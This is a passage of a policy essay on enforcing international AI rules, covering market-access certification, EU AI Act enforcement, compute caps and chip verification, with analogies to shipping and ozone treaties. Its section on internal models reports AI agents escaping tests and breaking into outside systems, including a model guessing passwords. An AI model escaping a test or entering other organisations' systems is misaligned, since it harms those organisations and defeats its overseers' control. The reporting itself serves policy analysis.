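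The original framework is still formally available for adoption. To adopt the new version in October 2027, governments must first approve its text in April. The rules could then take effect in 2029, and ships would have to comply by 2030. In the meantime, Tuvalu has threatened to go to the International Court of Justice or the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

### Why tacit acceptance didn't help

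Tacit acceptance shortens the wait after adoption, but it doesn't help secure the two-thirds majority that adoption requires. If governments adopt the framework in October 2027, 30 months will have passed since they approved it, almost twice the 16 months the rules then need to take effect. Tacit acceptance would have the same limitation in an AI treaty whose thresholds needed quick revision.

The procedure still worked for a less controversial rule that enough governments wanted. The April 2025 meeting also approved stricter limits on sulphur and other air pollutants from ships in the North-East Atlantic, which governments were due to adopt in October in the same package as the framework. The adjournment delayed both, but governments adopted the Atlantic limits separately in spring 2026. Under tacit acceptance, the amendment enters into force on 1 September 2027 and the limits apply to ships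 from 12 months later, according to the National Law Review.

Tacit acceptance may have made the October vote on the framework harder to win. When a change needs ratification, a government that dislikes it can let it pass and then not ratify it. Under tacit acceptance, the government has to object formally, and its ships may still have to comply in foreign ports. The United States therefore had good reason to stop the framework before adoption rather than opt out afterwards.

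### Changing satellite limits at home first

The US regulator, the FCC, changed the power limits for low-orbit satellites over the United States without waiting for other governments. It concluded that the international limits, which date from the 1990s, were stricter than necessary. Its April 2026 rules allow stronger signals and more beams per satellite. Amazon told the agency that this could increase the capacity of its satellite network by 700%, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Radio Regulations allow a country to accept signals above the international limits on its own territory, so the United States needed neither a reservation nor an ITU vote.

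Extending the change to other countries is much harder. Gerald Adams, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, supports it but admits the ITU has no established practice of adopting reforms that aren't on a conference's agenda. Michael Calabrese of New America, an American think tank, believes a standing agenda item would allow a proposal with enough technical evidence. Brazil is likely to resist because it has invested heavily in its own geostationary satellites. China might support the change even though it would help American companies, because its own planned constellations would also gain capacity.

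Adams hopes that SpaceX and Amazon will have operated under the new American limits for about a year by the 2027 conference. Their results should help show whether stronger signals cause the interference that SES and Viasat fear.

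## Market access as a way to enforce AI rules

Nearly all frontier AI companies come from two countries, though they sell in many. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, and their closest foreign competitors, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese. Europe's leading developer, France's Mistral, lags behind both groups, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). Most governments therefore have no frontier developer of their own to regulate, but they can set conditions on what foreign developers sell in their markets.

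The developers' losses if those markets closed are hard to estimate. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earns about half of its revenue outside the United States, but most of that comes from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more directly on selling access to their models, and many of their customers are abroad.

Customers also depend on developers, so a government may hesitate to ban a foreign model that its companies rely on. In June 2026 the American government cut off every foreign country from Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks. The cutoff caused alarm in Europe, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

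### Certifying governments instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using market access to enforce AI rules. States would set up an International AI Organization, which would agree on minimum standards for civilian AI. Each government would write the standards into law, and its regulator would supervise the companies. The organisation would then check whether the government had passed the laws and could enforce them. If so, it would certify the state rather than individual companies or models, an approach called jurisdictional certification.

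Certified states would ban AI products from uncertified ones. The ban would also cover products with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chain. If a Canadian company built an accounting program on a model from an uncertified state, Germany would have to refuse the program even if Canada itself had a certificate. Certified states could also stop exporting specialised chips to uncertified ones.

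As an example of a standard, Trager and colleagues suggest that governments license the development of large models. A company would have to tell its regulator about the training method, data and hardware before it started. The company or an outside body would assess the risks, and the regulator would control access to the finished model. Military and intelligence systems would need separate agreements.

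An optional rule in the plan would certify only states that enforce the agreement. Governments often fail to punish treaty violations because punishment is expensive and each hopes that another will do it. Under this rule, if France kept importing uncertified AI, it could lose its certificate, and Mistral could lose its customers in other certified states. A government could therefore avoid enforcing the agreement only if other governments cooperated.

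The rule would make the agreement harder to start, because governments would have to commit to trade bans in advance. Trager and colleagues also warn that if a very large market left, others might follow until only a voluntary version remained, or nothing at all. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the regime and use their trade policies to draw in the rest.

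If a small state could not afford its own AI regulator, the organisation could monitor companies for it, while the state kept the power to punish them. This resembles the work of a classification society, except that the government, rather than the company, would choose the inspector.

Large states would keep foreign inspectors away from their developers because inspectors might pass on technical secrets. But the organisation would still need to understand the latest methods to write good standards. Trager and colleagues propose confidentiality rules like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for intelligence reports, and accept that these would not fully solve the problem. They also suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries.

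### What the plan takes from shipping

The IMO audits flag states but leaves enforcement to port states, and Trager and colleagues borrow this arrangement for AI. They also draw on civil aviation, where a UN agency audits each country's safety oversight and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short.

The plan is closer to the ozone treaty's trade bans than to port state control in that nobody would inspect each product on arrival. A sound ship registered in a state with a poor record can still unload in Rotterdam, but a careful developer in an uncertified state could not sell there at all. A careless developer in a certified state could sell freely unless its own regulator caught it.

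The system would therefore depend on how well the organisation audited governments. IMO's audits are a discouraging model, since a state gets at least 18 months' notice and can keep the reports from the public. If AI audits were this weak, a developer could pick the most lenient certified state, much as a shipowner picks a flag, and no foreign inspector would check the developer's compliance. Trager and colleagues would let states run further checks of their own, but note that requiring these checks as a condition of trade could make the certificate less valuable.

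They offer two figures as evidence that such arrangements work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, but aircraft became safer for many reasons. The share of countries complying with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. However, a country can adopt the recommendations without having less money laundering. The studies of port inspections and shipping accidents are better evidence, but they concern inspections of individual ships, and this plan has no equivalent.

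### Four premises

For market access to make a developer follow the rules, four things have to be true:

1. The developer has more to lose from exclusion than it would gain by ignoring the rules.
2. Governments can stop the product from reaching customers.
3. They can find out where the product came from and whether it complies.
4. Enough markets take part that the developer can't simply sell elsewhere.

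The first and fourth are closely connected. Suppose a developer earns a yearly profit of $10 billion, of which $5 billion comes from the United States, $2 billion from the EU and $3 billion from other countries. Following the rules would cut that profit by $3 billion, mostly because slower releases would lose it customers. If only the EU enforces the rules, the developer would lose less by leaving the EU market than by complying. If the other countries enforce them too, leaving all of those markets would cost it $5 billion, so it complies.

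A tanker with a double hull has one in every port, but an AI developer can sell a thoroughly tested older model in Europe and a riskier new one everywhere else. Europeans would then get a safer product, but the company would still build the riskier one. Certifying the developer's home state deals with this better than regulating individual products, because the state would have to regulate every frontier model built on its territory to keep its certificate.

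### Models that the developer hosts

A hosted model runs in data centres that the developer owns or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet. The premises hold best for hosted models. The developer earns money from each customer and can cut customers off, as the American order of June 2026 showed from the seller's side. A government can also act against local resellers, payments and app stores. A person may get round a block by disguising their location, but a bank or a hospital is unlikely to rely on doing so.

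The EU began using app stores to enforce AI rules on 2 December 2026, when it banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta on the same day what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading. A few large companies control most of the ways apps reach phones, so regulators don't have to find every developer.

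Checking compliance is harder than blocking access. A regulator can test a hosted model by sending it questions, but the answers won't reveal what data the developer used or how well it protects the model from theft. The developer can also replace the model overnight, whereas a ship's hull changes slowly between surveys. The regulator therefore needs internal documents and access to the company, and has to either trust or verify what the company provides.

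### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their trained models' weights, the numbers that make up a model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then copy and run the model, which takes far less computing power than training it. Excluding the developer from a market doesn't remove copies already in circulation. A recall can reach the official download page and the large cloud companies that offer the model, but it can hardly reach a copy on someone's own server.

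The developer also earns nothing directly from a free download, so it may have little to lose from being shut out of a market unless it sells something else there. If even one developer outside the agreement publishes a capable model, people in every certified state can get it. A local company can then modify and rename the file, which makes its origin harder to establish.

A law can still apply to the developer when it publishes a model. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the EU's rules exempt some open models from paperwork, but not those that could cause large-scale harm. The rules may persuade a company with European customers to test a model before publishing it, but they have little effect on a company with no customers there.

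Products made with AI are even harder to control. If engineers in an uncertified state use a local model to design a pump, the pump contains no trace of the model. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced the same difficulty with circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, and they never banned such boards. A ban on goods made with uncertified AI would probably have to rely on manufacturers' own declarations.

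### Models that never leave the company

A developer may use its strongest model only inside the company, for example to write code or to help build the next model. The developer then benefits from the model without selling it, so foreign governments have no sale to forbid and no equivalent of a port call at which to inspect it. They may not even know that the model exists.

A model that has not reached the market can still do damage abroad. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Google have reported that their models also got into other organisations' systems during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes Google's case, in which a Gemini model guessed passwords and entered three companies' systems. Inspecting a finished product on its way to market would have come too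 late to prevent these break-ins.

Certification has an advantage here, because a licence to train a model applies whether or not the developer means to sell it. The home regulator would supervise the internal model, and other states would use access to their markets for the company's other products to keep that regulator strict. But they could react only if they learned that the regulator had ignored a problem, and the plan deliberately limits what foreigners can see.

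### Moving away, or selling elsewhere

A developer that disliked the rules could move to an uncertified state. This would help it much less than a change of flag helps a shipowner, because it would lose its customers in every certified state. It might gain more by keeping its headquarters in place and having a foreign subsidiary do the work the rules forbid. Under the plan, the company could not sell the results in certified states, but it could use them privately.

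The shadow fleet survives because buyers of sanctioned oil give it enough work. Frontier developers also have large alternative markets. A Chinese company can earn enough to survive in China, and an American one in the United States, so a group of countries that included neither would have much less power over these companies. Small countries might also prefer a cheap uncertified model to an expensive certified one.

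A group that included the United States would be in a far stronger position, since most frontier developers have their headquarters and home market there. But the United States could regulate those developers directly, so it would need trade bans mainly to protect them from less regulated competitors and to draw other states into the agreement.

### Whether trade law allows it

Trager and colleagues think world trade law would probably permit the bans, though they note that lawyers disagree about whether its rules cover AI. The main legal defence of the ozone trade bans was the GATT's health exception, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services has the same kind of exception. Both agreements also have exceptions for national security.

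A state that relies on the health exception may have to show that the ban is necessary. Judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) would consider four things:

- how important the aim is;
- how much the ban contributes to it;
- how severely the ban restricts trade;
- whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available.

Trager and colleagues are confident about the first, given the risks of AI. They expect the bans to pass overall if they follow an international standard and reduce those risks.

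The last point seems the hardest for their plan. A developer in an uncertified state could argue that testing its model would restrict trade less than excluding the model because of where it was made. An AI agreement would be easier to defend if it exempted outsiders that follow the rules, as the ozone treaty does, but someone would then have to inspect individual developers.

The security exceptions are also narrower than they look. The clause that best fits an AI ban applies in war or another "emergency in international relations". A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could review whether such an emergency existed.

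Trade law also favours technical rules that follow international standards. In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the WTO's appeals judges held that a body sets international standards only if all WTO members can join it. The new organisation might therefore lose some of this advantage if it started as a closed group of a few governments, which would be the quickest way to begin.

### The EU's powers over AI models

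The EU's AI Act already makes access to a large market depend on following AI safety rules. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the duties began in August 2025 and include keeping technical records and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce their risks, protect them from cyberattacks and report serious incidents.

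The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict the sale of a model, or withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. A rich developer might accept such a fine as a cost of moving fast, so the power to keep a model off the market is the stronger threat.

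So far the Commission has mostly asked for information, sending its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that one set dealt with security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Arab48, the recipients included Chinese companies.

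The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) relays but did not verify in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that investigations could follow.

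Four months is too soon to call the law a failure. The procedure for fines was still in draft in October (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). But the AI Office has only about 125 staff, and it depends heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which campaigners and researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results.

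American export orders also made the EU wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). A Dutch ship inspector doesn't need Liberia's permission to board a Liberian tanker, but an AI inspector may need the cooperation of the developer's government, at least while the model is on foreign computers.

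### Whether the EU can reach a model before its release

The Commission says its powers cover a model from the start of its main training run until its retirement. A spokesman told AFP that the Commission could act against any provider from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have written that the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development.

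The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that experts have reached no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. The Commission's reading seems easier to defend for a model that the developer later sells in Europe than for one it never releases, because in the first case the duties that begin with training concern a product on the EU market. The power to withdraw a model from sale would also achieve nothing against an unreleased model, though a fine might have some effect.

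Even when a model has already been released, withdrawing it may not fix the cause of the problem. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and now uses another. But the company's testing methods may be no safer than before.

### One market's law and an agreed standard

Under the AI Act, the EU checks companies directly instead of certifying their governments, so the Act is more like port state control than like the plan by Trager and colleagues. Its results will be better evidence of whether a large market can influence foreign developers than of whether certification would work.

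A single market can act without waiting for a treaty. Companies may also apply its rules worldwide because one set of practices is cheaper to run than several, as Apple and Microsoft did with EU privacy law. There are early signs of this with AI. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the AI Act. Meta has refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing commits a company to safety measures, but the company might have taken the same measures without the EU.

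Governments outside the EU had no say in the AI Act, and most of the strongest developers it regulates are American. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". The EU can't reply that the company's government accepted the same rule, as a country enforcing SOLAS in its ports can, so each large penalty risks becoming a trade dispute.

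## Limits on computing power and registration of training runs

Foreign governments cannot shut a model out of their markets if its developer never sells it, but they could still try to limit the computing used to build it. Most proposals of this kind would limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A treaty could then set a number for governments to enforce, as the Montreal Protocol did with tonnes of CFCs. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, such as 10²⁴, which is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

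### Two draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes two thresholds. States would have to prohibit companies and their own armed forces from developing, possessing or using any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers of models trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations would have to show that they follow rules on matters such as information security and outside audits. States would also report the number and location of advanced chips held in large concentrations. The draft leaves inspections and an enforcement agency to later negotiations, so at first governments would rely almost entirely on each other's reports.

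*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a much more detailed text, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. This text would also ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, possibly for decades. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

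Any training run above 10²² FLOP would need approval in advance. The developer would have to disclose its training code and data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. A technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

The draft would also require anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep their chips in a declared facility. Each state would have 120 days to register the location, type and number of these chips, and would update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

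The 16-chip limit is meant to fit the cap. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so breaking the main rule with an unregistered cluster would take a long time.

Both drafts set the cap below what companies already use. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. Miotti and Wasil's draft would ban the possession and use of all of them, including those whose weights anyone can download.

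Both drafts cap the computing power used in each training run but set no national total, whereas the Montreal Protocol limits a country's total tonnage of ozone-depleting substances. A country could therefore host any number of runs just below the cap. Capping each run makes sense if the danger comes mainly from a single very capable model.

### Few suppliers, and something to count

The closest similarity between AI chips and CFCs is that few companies make them. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the machines that print their circuits. China is developing its own suppliers, but for now a regulator would have only a few factories to watch.

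However, a refrigerator maker uses a tonne of CFC once, while a chip keeps computing for years. A limit on chip production would slow companies down without capping their total computation, and it wouldn't affect the chips they already own. The 2025 draft therefore requires states to find existing chips as well as track new ones.

Computing operations are harder to count than tonnes. One of the two drafts counts 32-bit operations, while the other mainly counts less precise 16-bit ones. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that researchers also disagree about whether to include compute used after the main training run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. A developer might stay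 under a threshold by splitting a run between data centres, or by training a small model on a larger one's answers.

There is also no equivalent of ozone-depleting potential for comparing the danger of different training runs. Scholefield and colleagues list proposals for international thresholds that start anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Scher and colleagues say they chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous.

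### The same cap, a stronger model

A tonne of CFC-12 does about as much damage today as it did in 1987. An operation of training compute produces a more capable model every year, because researchers keep finding better algorithms. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, then after t years a fixed cap permits

effective training = cap × gᵗ.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the same cap will permit nine times as much effective training after two years. To keep the permitted capability constant, governments would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ to about 1.1 × 10²³ operations by then, and to 10²² after a little over four years. In the 2025 draft, 10²² is only the threshold for monitoring runs. The limit on unregistered chips would weaken too. Sixteen H100s now need two years for a run of 10²⁴ operations, but after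 two years of algorithmic progress they could match the result in about 81 days.

Other estimates are very different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a yearly gain of two to six times. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a common scale of ability and estimated a gain of about ten times a year, but they call this estimate quite unreliable, and their results ranged from 2 to 400 times a year.

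Efficiency may improve much more slowly in small training runs than in large ones. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations from those years and could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, or about 1.5 times a year at most. Much of the remaining gain appeared only in larger runs.

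| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Effective training under a fixed cap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| At most about 1.5 times, in small runs | Gundlach and colleagues | At most about 2.3 times |
| 2 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 4 times |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 9 times |
| 6 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 36 times |
| 10 times | Ho and colleagues | 100 times |

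The slower rate is probably a better guide to what someone could do with a small hidden cluster than to runs near the cap. An average can also hide sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of seven.

Better hardware adds to the problem by making each operation cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of a $10 million training run to about $660,000 in two years, and many more organisations could then afford to break the rules.

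A cap would still slow progress. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, this has increased effective training compute about fifteenfold a year. A fixed cap would leave only the efficiency gain. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that this would not pause AI development. The 2025 draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient algorithms. The ozone treaty never needed a similar restriction on research, because it depended on chemists inventing better substitutes.

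### Ability added after training

A developer can also improve a model after its main training run by training it further on particular tasks, writing better prompts, or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Of these, only further training counts towards the limits in the 2025 draft. Better prompts don't count because they leave the model itself unchanged.

Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that existing models didn't seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. They warned that if this changed, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would be more invasive. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI companies were reporting by October 2026 that AI had sped up their own research.

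Tadepalli modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The biggest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency improves, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. The model leaves out the compute that developers need for training and experiments, so it can't be used to predict what a cap would achieve, but the result is a reason to doubt that limiting the number of chips would be enough.

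### What outsiders could detect

CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, so scientists could detect illegal production long after it happened. A training run leaves no comparable trace once it ends, but while it lasts it uses electricity and gives off heat that satellites can detect with infrared cameras.

How much this helps depends on the size of the data centre. Scher and colleagues think that one with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that anything below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Models below the frontier can also take a lot of computing to train, yet Ansari reports that training the language model BLOOM used only about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Electricity use also doesn't show whether a data centre is training AI or running a climate simulation,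 and nobody has published how often such a method would raise false alarms.

No one can measure the world's total computing and compare it with governments' reports the way scientists did with CFC-11. Records of chip production come closest, but they show only how much computing is possible.

### Chip export controls

The United States already restricts access to compute through export controls. In October 2022 and October 2023 it limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, using performance thresholds to define which chips were covered. The controls extend to chipmaking equipment, including ASML's most advanced machines.

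Controls on chip sales limit who can buy chips but not what buyers do with them. Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale or to detect resale through a third country. A restricted company may also rent computing power abroad or combine many weaker chips.

Unlike the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, these controls don't enforce a shared limit. A Chinese company can't regain access by training smaller models, and the controls don't limit training by American companies. The United States can also loosen them on its own. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China.

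The 2025 draft would use export controls as an incentive to join a treaty. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to non-members. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by Anthony Aguirre, proposes a similar arrangement and adds technical help for members.

### Checking the equipment or checking its use

Mitchell found that tanker owners obeyed MARPOL's equipment rules far more often than its discharge limits because inspectors could see the equipment. Some rules on chips could work the same way. An inspector can count the chips in a declared building, compare their serial numbers with the register and look at the cables between them.

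The cables matter because, with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. A data centre with slow connections can serve customers but would struggle to train a large model. Limiting the cables is a little like requiring separate ballast tanks on ships, except that an operator could replace the cables after the inspector left.

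Rules about what the chips compute are closer to limits on what ships discharge at sea. Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or control computing through hardware, and rates how close each is to working. One method uses power, network and chip data to recognise AI training, and has reached 95% accuracy in tests. If it were right 95% of the time about both training and other work, and 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs, it would catch 95 of them but also wrongly flag 495 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works when the operator is trying to hide training.

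The ban on algorithm research would be even harder to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. But Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without being noticed.

A meter built into each chip could turn a rule about use into a rule about equipment. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they are designed for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's software. An operator might therefore falsify the count, as the crew of the MSC Samira III did with their oil monitor. A more secure proposal would spread 10,000 small circuits across the chip, each allowing only as much computing as a licence permitted. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors.

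Nobody has built a working prototype of such a system. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had it. Even on the faster timetable of five and a half years, if efficiency tripled every year, a fixed cap would end up permitting about 420 times as much effective training. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. They might not have to be impossible to break, though. It may be enough that tampering leaves evidence, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

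### A register of planned training runs

As a simpler first step, governments could require developers to register large training runs before they start. Each entry could list the developer, the location, the chips and the approximate number of operations. Regulators would then know about models that companies never meant to sell, and could prepare tests before training finished. They still wouldn't know what a model would be able to do, because nobody can predict this with confidence.

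A register lists only what developers declare, so inspectors would have to compare it with the work the chips actually did. Suppose a company has 10,000 H100 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second, and runs them at half that speed. Together they perform about 4.3 × 10²³ operations a day, so a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations would take 2.3 days. The company would need to misreport less than 8% of a month's computing to hide it. The 2025 draft would let inspectors rerun declared work to check whether the company had described it truthfully.

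Such a register gives a company no obvious reason to exaggerate, since a larger entry only attracts more scrutiny. A company is more likely to understate a run to keep it below a threshold. Companies would have a reason to exaggerate if governments used the register to divide up a limited supply of computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes quotas on chip production and on the use of compute, and the 2025 draft allows limits on yearly chip production.

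Suppose two companies each need 10 units of computing power, only 15 are available, and officials divide them in proportion to planned use. If both are honest, each gets 7.5. If one claims to need 90, it gets 13.5 and its honest competitor gets 1.5. The competitor will probably exaggerate next time, as satellite sponsors do when a filing costs them little.

Quotas based on past use would avoid this only if the baseline year had ended before companies expected a quota. Otherwise, they could run their chips on pointless work to increase their share. A CFC producer that inflated its output would have had to sell or store the extra gas, but a company can delete the results of unwanted calculations for free. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, the company would pay for little more than the electricity. It could also run pointless work to keep its quota under a rule that cancels unused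 quotas.

An auction would make exaggeration expensive, though it would favour the richest developers. The caps in the two drafts avoid the problem because they apply to each run, so nobody has to divide up a total.

### Revising the cap

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fixed cap permits about 4.3 times as much effective training after 16 months, the minimum time between the adoption of a MARPOL amendment and its entry into force under tacit acceptance. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties review their thresholds at least once a year. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months.

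The 2025 draft would allow much faster changes. The head of the technical body could change the cap immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with only the United States and China, each with a veto, so other members would have no vote on a limit that bound their companies.

Officials would also need a way to choose the new cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing models on a broad set of tasks and changing the cap when one reaches a given score with less compute than before. If a result that took 10²⁴ operations last year takes 4 × 10²³ this year, the cap would fall by 60%. This works only if officials learn about the improvement, and a company that has found a better algorithm has good reason to keep it secret.

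Governments could instead agree on a schedule of cuts in advance, as they did for CFCs. But over two years, a schedule based on a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency would let effective training quadruple if the true gain was sixfold, and would cut it by more than half if the true gain was twofold.

Not everyone expects thresholds to fall. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Ansari reports a recommendation to raise this to 10²⁶. The EU's threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, so it may have to rise as companies train larger ones, whereas a cap meant to limit capability has to fall as algorithms improve.

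Governments might also want to raise a cap once they knew how to develop stronger models safely. Finke recommends imposing limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. A lot of developers' money would depend on those conditions, and Finke expects developers to put substantial effort into meeting them whether or not AI had become any safer.

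## Whether AI companies and their governments would agree

In 1986 DuPont supported a treaty to limit CFC emissions, but a year later it still saw no need for the treaty to require cuts. AI companies' statements in 2026 similarly leave open what limits they would accept, because a company can support an agreement in principle long before it accepts a particular limit.

### From a letter to a waiting period

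In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a slowdown would work only if developers could check that their rivals had slowed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the company feared the "least cautious" would otherwise catch up. OpenAI joined Anthropic's call for an international watchdog the same month, according to Gizmodo.

In late July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the option of a slowdown and did not ask for one yet. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, though OpenAI spoke of a need to pace development "at some point in the future".

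One count quoted by Mowshowitz found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. The CFC case would suggest the opposite order. DuPont could give up CFCs fairly easily because they were a small part of its business, and Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, depends far less on selling AI models than Anthropic does. The likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, so the count is better evidence of its staff's views than of what a limit would cost each company.

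Amodei (2026) went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

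OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

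One reason Amodei asked for government help is that companies that agree to slow down may break competition law. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman replied that they could start without an exemption from that law. CFC producers didn't need an exemption to make the cuts the Montreal Protocol required, because governments set the limits and each company only had to obey them.

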